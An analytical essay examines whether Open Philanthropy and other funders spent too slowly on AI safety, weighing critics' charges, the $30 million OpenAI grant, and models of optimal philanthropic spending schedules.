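A former researcher at CHAI, an academic centre that Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that in 2020 Open Philanthropy as a whole had expected AGI in about 30 years and put the chance of ruin at about 10%. But he doubted that this had much effect on its technical grants. Another reply, apparently by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, went further. He believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. He cited Karnofsky's statement about priorities as evidence for the dates, but offered nothing similar for the level of risk. Redwood has received a great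 deal of money from Open Philanthropy, so he isn't a neutral witness, though he also said he had found some of the research from that period silly.

A funder could plausibly expect AI in 30 years but choose projects for the chance that it comes in ten. That explains only which projects Open Philanthropy picked, not the size of its budget, which neither reply addressed. A funder who thinks AI is probably decades away has a reason to save money for later, whatever kind of research it prefers.

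Yudkowsky thinks that when a funder pays for papers "just in case", while believing the danger is distant and unlikely, the papers tend to do more harm than good. In his view, spending more under the same beliefs would have made things worse, so his criticism doesn't support the argument that Open Philanthropy should have given more to the field as it was in 2016.

The field was small. In August 2015 Karnofsky's organisation reported that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. A donor offering $10 million a year would have offered about five times their combined budgets. Karnofsky also saw few grants in 2016 that he could make without a lot of staff work.

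He also went slowly because he feared that a funder who promoted research without the support of leading AI scientists could make them take the subject less seriously. He wanted plenty of advice before any major grant, and his team had asked to talk with 35 researchers and had spoken to 25. Open Philanthropy announced this caution in advance, so it was a deliberate policy, though critics can still call it a bad one.

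However, some evidence suggests that existing organisations could have used more money. Karnofsky also wrote in 2016 that some of them had "substantial room for more funding". A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send. If so, MIRI missed out on up to $1 million, about a year's budget, partly for a reason unrelated to any lack of projects or staff.

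That one grant doesn't show a large shortfall across the field. Berger's admissions don't go back this far. Berger and Oehlsen still defend the early approach, arguing that there was little obvious work to fund. They also point out that the 2016 forecast felt bold then and now looks accurate or even cautious.

### Did Open Philanthropy choose to be short of staff?

In response to the staffing explanation, Cirstea pointed out that Open Philanthropy could give away more dollars per hour of staff time. It has since done this on a large scale, with grants such as the $160 million for Resolution.

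The explanation also dated back eight years, to 2016, when Karnofsky described the organisation as "short on capacity relative to funding". By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its staff in two years, to about 110, and added five programme areas, so it could evidently hire when it wanted to. For part of that time, one person was running the technical AI programme almost alone. The new recruits couldn't simply have moved to that programme, because a specialist in air quality can't necessarily judge a proposal on interpretability. But senior managers spent time setting up the new programmes, and they could have spent more of it filling the vacancy in technical AI.

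Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, made a similar complaint before Favaloro's call for proposals opened. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given technical AI safety "surprisingly little" support in recent years, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker, while doing more for recruitment and policy. Another participant was baffled that hundreds of people were going through training programmes when there was so little money to employ them afterwards. He thought this was unfair to them and a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

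A further comment, apparently also by Gooen, gave several causes: good candidates were scarce, Open Philanthropy hadn't paid enough attention to hiring, and people disagreed about whether the existing technical groups were worth funding. He also thought Cotra had a conflict of interest over organisations connected with the researcher Paul Christiano, which would matter far more in a team of one than in a team of ten, where a colleague could take over the grant. He suspected that more could have been done if the leaders had made technical research a major priority. Favaloro agreed with Gooen that a lack of staff had held back the grants, but didn't say that the shortage was a choice.

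Open Philanthropy had already funded technical research without technical staff in 2015, when it helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's grant round and a panel of experts selected the projects. Karnofsky wrote that his organisation wouldn't have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose. It could have set up another panel when the technical team left in 2021. Many of the best judges would have worked for likely applicants because the field was still small, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund had the same problem and still made grants.

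One case suggests that Open Philanthropy sometimes saved money when it was supposedly short of time. An anonymous grantee described receiving $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund while negotiating with Open Philanthropy in early 2023. Open Philanthropy then offered enough to cover the grantee's smaller budget, minus the $200,000. The grantee found this understandable but felt that the other fund had got nothing extra for its money. An employee who didn't know the details agreed that a funder that has promised support generally shouldn't reduce its grant by the full amount another funder gives. This happened soon after FTX collapsed, when many groups needed rescuing, so money may have felt scarce.

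Jason Green-Lowe has a different complaint about staff. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and shut down after the main funders turned it down for funding. In June 2025 he checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. He found no one who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One person had spent ten years in a senior fundraising job, and five others had some experience at ordinary charities, but not in making grants.

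The census suggests that funders could have recruited from a much larger pool. Green-Lowe pointed out that Washington was full of experienced people looking for work in 2025, and suggested hiring headhunters if nobody had time to run a search. But he counted people's backgrounds rather than open jobs, and an experienced grantmaker from a housing charity might still struggle to tell good alignment research from bad. He also wanted funders to score each application against detailed written criteria. That might improve decisions, and clear criteria could discourage hopeless applications, but the scoring system would take time to set up and use.

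Berger has conceded that Open Philanthropy hired too slowly, but not that it could have avoided the shortage by using outside experts or lowering its standards for recruits.

### Did the donor want to spend faster?

In 2026, during an online argument about how quickly OpenAI's charitable foundation could give away billions, one commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy was slow mainly because Moskovitz didn't want to spend the money faster. The commenter wrote that if he did, Open Philanthropy could lower its bar for grants or give more to GiveWell. The commenter cited no source and was talking about all of Open Philanthropy's giving, not just AI.

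The allegation is fairly plausible for global health. GiveWell already has a list of charities that can take more money, so a donor can increase spending with one decision, as the $1 billion commitment of July 2026 showed. AI safety had no such intermediary in 2023, so Cotra would still have had to find the grants even with a bigger budget.

For AI, the order of events also counts against the allegation. In March 2025, Berger had not yet decided whether to advise Good Ventures to speed up its spending, and a year later he said Good Ventures was eager to do so. Moskovitz and Tuna may have expressed their wishes privately, but there is no public record of their advisers recommending a faster pace and being refused.

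There is better evidence that Good Ventures limited one kind of AI grant. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants. He said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy projects to several funders. When a reader asked about his omission of Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

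He said the limit was vague, might change, and was much narrower than critics had claimed. He also denied that it kept spending down. His team had looked for such projects for years and found few that were good enough, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors.

A critic in the thread, apparently Oliver Habryka, estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that people would therefore avoid founding groups that Good Ventures wouldn't support. He also thought that staff had to stay on good terms with the couple behind Good Ventures and would find it hard to judge a grant fairly if they knew the couple disliked it. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, especially for his AI policy team, and that his team had consistently helped right-of-centre projects find money.

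Habryka's argument about founders is hard to test, because nobody can count the organisations that people decided not to start. It also weakens Muehlhauser's defence, since a shortage of good projects could partly result from the donor's known preferences. But it concerns a particular kind of policy work, so it is no reason to think that Moskovitz's reluctance kept the technical budget at $46 million.

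### Too little advocacy?

Green-Lowe mainly criticizes the funders' strategy. By his count, US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and he thinks the ratio should be reversed. He argues that researchers had already produced plenty of good proposals, but there was nobody to turn them into bills and persuade politicians to pass them. He doesn't think funders necessarily need to spend more, and he would even accept slightly smaller grants if they used the savings to hire people with political experience.

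He blames the funders' backgrounds. He wrote that most grantmakers had come from research, so they understood research proposals better and felt more comfortable with them. One evaluator of his application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that they were not a Washington insider and had relied on what others there had said.

Open Philanthropy had other reasons to be wary of advocacy. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulating AI at that stage would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. He worried that people he paid to talk about the dangers would have an incentive to attract attention and might bring on bad laws. He was willing to fund policy analysis, even if the analysts ended up arguing against regulation.

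More recently, Muehlhauser has defended the emphasis on quieter work. He credits concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, mostly to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. Yet he also called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and wanted people who expect disaster to say so loudly. Green-Lowe could fairly ask why more of the money didn't go to building political will if that is the main obstacle.

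When Open Philanthropy rejected his own group, it praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It also said it applied an "especially high bar" to organisations that lobby, because the tax treatment is worse, the grants are more sensitive and fewer donors will pay for them. It wrote that there were several good advocacy groups and "not enough donors to fund them all". Longview Philanthropy likewise told him that it knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could fund.

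So the funders said that money was short for this kind of work. That fits badly with the idea that only a lack of staff or good projects held back AI grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna were better placed than anyone to supply the missing money. But Green-Lowe has an obvious stake in the matter, and his group's rejection doesn't show that a stronger lobbying organisation would also have failed. He thinks his group lost its funding largely because one colleague lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and funders read too much into it.

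Another critic accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers, but said that this had become less common. Blocking such attempts would be much worse than declining to pay for advocacy. However, the critic named no cases, and outsiders cannot check the accusation without names or documents.

It is hard to say what evidence would settle the argument about strategy. Green-Lowe suggested counting meetings with politicians, press coverage and changes to legislation. He also liked an idea he had heard from a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who described estimating how many millionths of the risk of catastrophe each project would remove. The manager later told him that such estimates were very difficult to get right, so grantmakers mostly had to use their judgement. The ratio of researchers to advocates can't settle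 the argument either, because the right ratio depends on how much good one more researcher or advocate would do.

An Open Philanthropy employee said in a forum discussion that the organisation was keen to support communications and advocacy, but that it had "taken us a while" to find staff who could understand the opportunities and begin funding them. The employee thus admitted a delay in an area that Berger's own admissions don't cover, but gave no dates or amounts.

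### How the funders have answered

| Charge | Who makes it | Status | The funders' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI budget was far too small for the funder's beliefs | Cirstea | Partly conceded | Berger agrees about technical research in 2024, but has not said so about AI as a whole |
| Open Philanthropy hired too slowly | Gooen and others | Conceded | Berger says so for all work on catastrophic risks |
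| It could have avoided the staff shortage | Cirstea, Gooen | Partly conceded | Staff accept that capacity held back grants, but cite a lack of qualified candidates |
| Spending was already too low before 2020 | Some critics of the early programme | Disputed | Berger and Oehlsen say there was little obvious work to fund |
| Mistaken forecasts controlled the early grants | Yudkowsky | Unaddressed | No official answer; researchers with ties to the funder dispute it |
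| Moskovitz didn't want to spend faster | An online commenter | Disputed | Muehlhauser blames a lack of good projects in the area Good Ventures avoided; Berger calls the donor eager to accelerate |
| Too little money went to advocacy | Green-Lowe | Partly conceded | An employee admits a slow start; Muehlhauser defends the emphasis on quieter work |

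## Would earlier spending have achieved more?

Earlier spending would probably have achieved more, at least in the years just before 2025, though the gain may have been smaller than the later budgets suggest. Funders were too slow only if the money they held back would have done more good at the time than it did later. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence comes from the results of early grants, some arithmetic, and a few formal models that depend heavily on guesses.

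### What takes years to build

Berger's main example of a successful early grant is the training programme MATS, which grew out of $250,000 in funding in 2019 and began with five fellows. Berger reported that by early 2025 it was training more than 100 people a year, a twentyfold increase, or a little over four doublings. A programme can't easily double four times in one year, whatever its budget, because it has to find mentors, learn whom to admit and train its own staff. If the first grant had come two years later, MATS might well have been two years behind in 2025, and a large grant that year wouldn't have made up the difference.

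MATS now accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. At that acceptance rate, a cohort of 100 has between 1,400 and 2,500 applicants, so a lack of interested people no longer limits the programme. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of the programme's effect than it looks, because MATS picks from a large pool of people who already want to work in the field, and many of them would have found another way in. Berger is also not a neutral judge of MATS, since his wife joined its staff in December 2025, which he discloses.

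Experienced people mattered in 2023, when governments suddenly wanted advice about AI. Berger wrote that grantees contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and to the US executive order on AI that year. He thought that without the earlier field-building, fewer people would have been able to help and policymakers would have moved more slowly. A donor who waited for ChatGPT could have paid for a new think tank in 2023, but not for analysts who had already spent five years on the subject. Some of what the grantees achieved didn't last, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

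Grantmakers also need time to learn the job. When Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal programme in 2015, it worried publicly that he was too inexperienced because he was only a couple of years out of law school. Berger now cites him as a model of someone who takes responsibility for a whole problem. If the technical AI programme had found a lasting leader in 2021, that person would have had three years of practice by 2024.

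Berger writes in the 2026 letter that many of the organisation's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less started the grantee themselves. Such opportunities can't be found among unfunded proposals. Favaloro's difficulty in finding excellent projects that were ready for money therefore doesn't show that little could have been done, though it does suggest that extra money would have achieved much less without extra staff to seek out opportunities.

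### Research that goes out of date

The early technical grants disappointed Open Philanthropy's staff, and more grants of the same kind might have disappointed them too. Even good research can lose its value as AI changes. In notes to his and Corlouer's 2022 model of AI safety spending, Tristan Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

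Spread over the intervening 28 years, or the 38 that Cook used in his calculation, that is a fairly slow decay.

His guesses, spread over 28 years, imply research loses between 8% and 28% of its value in two years, and between 35% and 81% in ten. The risk of research going out of date is therefore a serious objection to a much larger budget in 2016, but only a modest one to a larger budget in 2024.

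Some work goes out of date much faster. Cotra's call for better tests of AI agents led to $25 million in grants, and Berger wrote in March 2025 that new benchmarks regularly became obsolete soon after release. But people use benchmarks as warnings, so the benchmarks have to exist before the danger does. The same $25 million would have bought little of use in 2019, when there were hardly any agents to test. If it had been spent in 2026, the tests would have come too late to give that warning.

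Sceptics also argue that AI companies would have done much of the research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. If others will do most of the work, the timing of a philanthropist's spending hardly matters. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is probably that it doesn't properly account for outside research. The objection is stronger for interpretability, which companies have commercial reasons to study, than for AI control, which a nonprofit, Redwood Research, pioneered. AI control tries to get useful work safely out of a system that may be untrustworthy.

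### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

A larger early budget could also have done harm. The most disputed case is a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical blog post from the same period, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

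OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join the board, visit roughly once a week and, with another director, oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it was right about the company's importance. It also thought working closely with such a company would be more useful than backing any single line of research.

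Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may explain why Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI's importance early, but they also make it harder to trust the funder's judgement that the partnership was worth $30 million.

Critics think the money helped start a dangerous race. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses were about $32 million. The grant, at $10 million a year, would have covered almost a third of that. But OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion. A forum commenter, apparently Moskovitz, who had gone through the old correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner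 or received more from those backers.

Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. If OpenAI had no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of success. If it already had $1 billion, its chance would be above 99.99%, and the commenter accepted that another $30 million would make almost no difference. The effect of the $30 million therefore depends heavily on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could have drawn on.

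The grant's effect on OpenAI's reputation may have mattered more. The 2017 blog post argued that OpenAI was getting a public endorsement as a safety-minded venture. One defender of the grant estimated that people worried about AI risk who went to work at OpenAI had sped up AI by six months to three years, far more than the money did. He didn't think the grant was the reason most of them joined. If it was responsible for a twentieth of the speedup, it brought powerful AI nine days to eight weeks closer. He still thought it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant, because of the influence that came with the board seat.

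That influence is hard to measure, and it didn't last. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped start Anthropic. In November 2023, a board that included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. In an interview before the dismissal, Karnofsky said he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable.

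In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI had led to concrete changes at the company. A detailed answer would be more useful than a guess about how much the grant sped up AI. The grant is also weak evidence of what a bigger budget would have done in 2023 or 2024, when Cotra was funding tests and safety research rather than buying a seat at a company that built advanced AI.

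### What was a dollar worth in 2024?

Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns to spending are logarithmic, which allows a rough estimate of how much good is lost by waiting. If *x* is spending in a given year and *a* is the size of the opportunity set (how much there is worth funding), the total good done is *a* × ln *x*, and one more dollar adds *a*/*x*. Doubling the opportunity set therefore doubles the value of the next dollar at the same level of spending.

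Coefficient Giving's wider AI total rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion in 2026. If *a* stayed the same, a dollar in 2024 was worth about six times as much as a dollar in 2026. But the field was growing, by 50% a year according to Berger's 2024 estimate, which covers all catastrophic risks. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply *a* by 2.25 and lower the ratio to about 2.6.

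| Yearly growth of *a* | *a* in 2026, with 2024 as 1 | Value of a 2024 dollar in 2026 dollars | The same, if saved money earns 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.56 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 150% | 6.25 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 200% | 9.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Waiting achieves more when the last two columns fall below 1. Without investment returns, that happens once opportunities grow by more than about 144% a year, or about 132% with a 5% return. If opportunities grow by 50% a year, saved money has to earn about 63% a year to make waiting worthwhile.

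These figures are sensitive to their inputs. They use one funder's spending, but the formula should use the whole field's. If other donors gave $100 million in each year, the ratio at 50% growth falls from 2.6 to 1.8. The $1 billion is also a forecast of commitments, some of which will pay for work in 2027 and 2028. Berger's 50% figure covered pandemics as well as AI, and he thought growth might already be slowing. But better AI systems have since given technical researchers more to study, so *a* may have grown faster for AI than he expected.

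A deeper problem is that the funder chose *x* partly by looking at *a*. A funder that always spends until its last dollar only just meets the same standard will spend six times as much when there are six times as many good opportunities. The spending figures therefore can't rule out that the rise from $168 million to $1 billion was a correct response to opportunities that grew by 144% a year. Berger's own judgement that technical spending was too low in 2024 counts against this explanation, as do Cotra's similar remarks in 2023.

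The ratio of 2.6 also applies only to the first extra dollars. If Coefficient Giving could have rearranged all the money it committed or expects to commit from 2024 to 2026, the best split would have been roughly $320 million, $480 million and $720 million, instead of $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion. This assumes that opportunities grow by 50% a year and that investments return nothing. The better split would have achieved as much as raising each of the three actual budgets by about 8%. That is a lot of money, but a much smaller effect than a sixfold difference in the value of a dollar.

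This calculation understates the value of early spending because it treats *a* as growing by itself. Grants such as the one that led to MATS are partly why there are now more people to fund. If an extra training programme in 2024 had left the field with more good researchers in 2026, each dollar spent in 2026 would also have done more good.

### Models of the best spending schedule

Cook and Corlouer tried to capture more of this with a model in which one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over how people develop AI, and savings. Research and influence build up but also decay, and influence decays quickly, with a half-life of under three years. Together they determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly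 again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance of a good outcome, given the user's beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

If returns are logarithmic, the first dollars are always the most valuable. But if returns follow an S-shaped curve, a funder that starts far from success may get little for its first dollars and do better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve.

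Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending produces only about 23% more progress that year, because progress grows with spending to the power of 0.3. The value of another dollar then falls more slowly as spending grows than it does under the logarithmic rule. With his exponent, another dollar in 2024 would still have achieved more than one in 2026: about 3.5 times as much if opportunities were fixed, but only 1.5 times as much if they grew by 50% a year.

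The results depend heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive. If the median date is 2030 and safety is hard, the best schedule spends an average of about 35% of the funder's capital a year this decade. If the median is 2040 and safety is of medium difficulty, it spends about 12%. If the median is 2050 and safety is hard, it spends around 5% or 6.5%. After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about 4% a year of its money for catastrophic risks.

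Cook and Corlouer also compared these schedules with spending a steady 4% a year. In the middle case, the best schedule did about 15% better, which would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. With a median AGI forecast of 2030, the gain was between 12% and 39%, depending on how hard safety is. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it was under 2%. A funder that wrongly believed AGI was decades away could therefore have reasonably thought that spending slowly would barely reduce the chance of success.

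*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a follow-up by Cook (2022), estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AGI will arrive. Moving from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and changing the spending to match, improved the result by 40%. A correction in the other direction improved it by 20%, so by his estimates, expecting AGI too late is the worse mistake.

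In the model, waiting to spend can still be better even when AGI will probably come soon. This happens if success is unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, if other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime, and if influence either matters little or doesn't become much more expensive. For example, someone who thinks success is nearly hopeless if AGI arrives within ten years might save money in case it takes thirty.

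I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook warned that he had spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of his estimates. A reader of Cook and Corlouer noticed that in all the results spending was heaviest after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was absurd enough to refute the model.

When Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, they counted about $32 billion as available to effective altruists, including $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was gone within weeks. In their model, a funder with much less money spends a smaller share of it each year, so the best spending rate after the collapse was probably lower than the one they had published.

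They also assumed that returns to spending stay constant over time, although they knew that real funders lacked staff to assess projects. In 2023, one person made most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, so it couldn't have spent 12% of its AI money well that year. A funder following the model would first have had to hire more staff.

Unlike Cook and Corlouer's model, the earlier one in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that the funder makes a decision only once a decade and that any money left when AGI arrives still has value. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money is worth nothing in their model. Donors are now having much the same argument about whether money left over when AGI arrives will have value.

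### Should donors save for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and make AI improve faster and faster. In July 2026, Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that large donors should save most of their money for that period. They made the case in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode about work in progress. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times if transformative AI is coming. They also argue that AI workers could replace human ones, so charities could expand without years of hiring.

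Manifund soon replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30–50% was closer. Manifund distributes donors' money, so it has an interest in the answer. It also suggested, half-jokingly, that someone give $100 million to its own programme.

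Manifund argues that MacAskill and Davidson's tenfold return, though far above the table's ratios, such as 2.6, doesn't settle the case for waiting, because future donors already hold shares in AI companies and their money will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of the field's money. A donor who waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion adds it to $1 trillion a year from everyone else. By the *a*/*x* rule, the opportunity set would have to grow about fiftyfold for the donor who waits to break even.

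MacAskill and Davidson could reply that it will, because if AI can do most research, a donor could buy vast amounts of work on biodefence or interpretability that nobody can buy today. The disagreement would then be mostly about how fast *a* will grow, which is also the most uncertain number in the comparison of 2024 with 2026.

Cotra had considered a similar plan for Open Philanthropy. She told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of its grant money went on salaries, and that in a few years most of it might need to go on AI labour instead. But she thought the leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge more than a charity could pay. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning computer chips or shares in companies that make them, but it would still need access to the models. It would also need a new way to make decisions, since grants at the time passed through two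 to four layers of staff and nobody would let a junior employee commit $1 billion.

She thought a funder should start some work without waiting. However capable AI becomes at designing protective equipment, it takes a long time to build stockpiles, and also to build political support for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. MacAskill similarly thinks the best use of money now is often to prepare to give more, and more effectively, later. He worries that his whole argument might fail if large-scale philanthropy depends on learning from experience at a pace that AI can't speed up. Manifund thinks it does, because both organisations and donors need practice.

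A harsher critic objected that by the time of an intelligence explosion, either humanity will already have lost or money for safety will be abundant. One reader suggested the two sides may be worried about different things. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures will be far better than others, and that people may still be able to influence the outcome quite late. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has less reason to hold money back.

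Forethought's case for waiting is much weaker when it addresses small donors. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, a 2026 blog post, describes a household that is drawing down its ordinary savings to give more now. Part of its reasoning is that early money can prepare organisations to use the larger sums that people made rich by AI may soon give. The household is still putting $51,000 into retirement accounts, so it isn't planning only for a future in which AI soon changes the world.

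Berger and Cotra never cited a possible intelligence explosion as the reason for the low technical budgets of 2023 and 2024. It would have been a poor reason to delay training researchers or starting organisations, the kind of preparation that even MacAskill wants donors to fund early.
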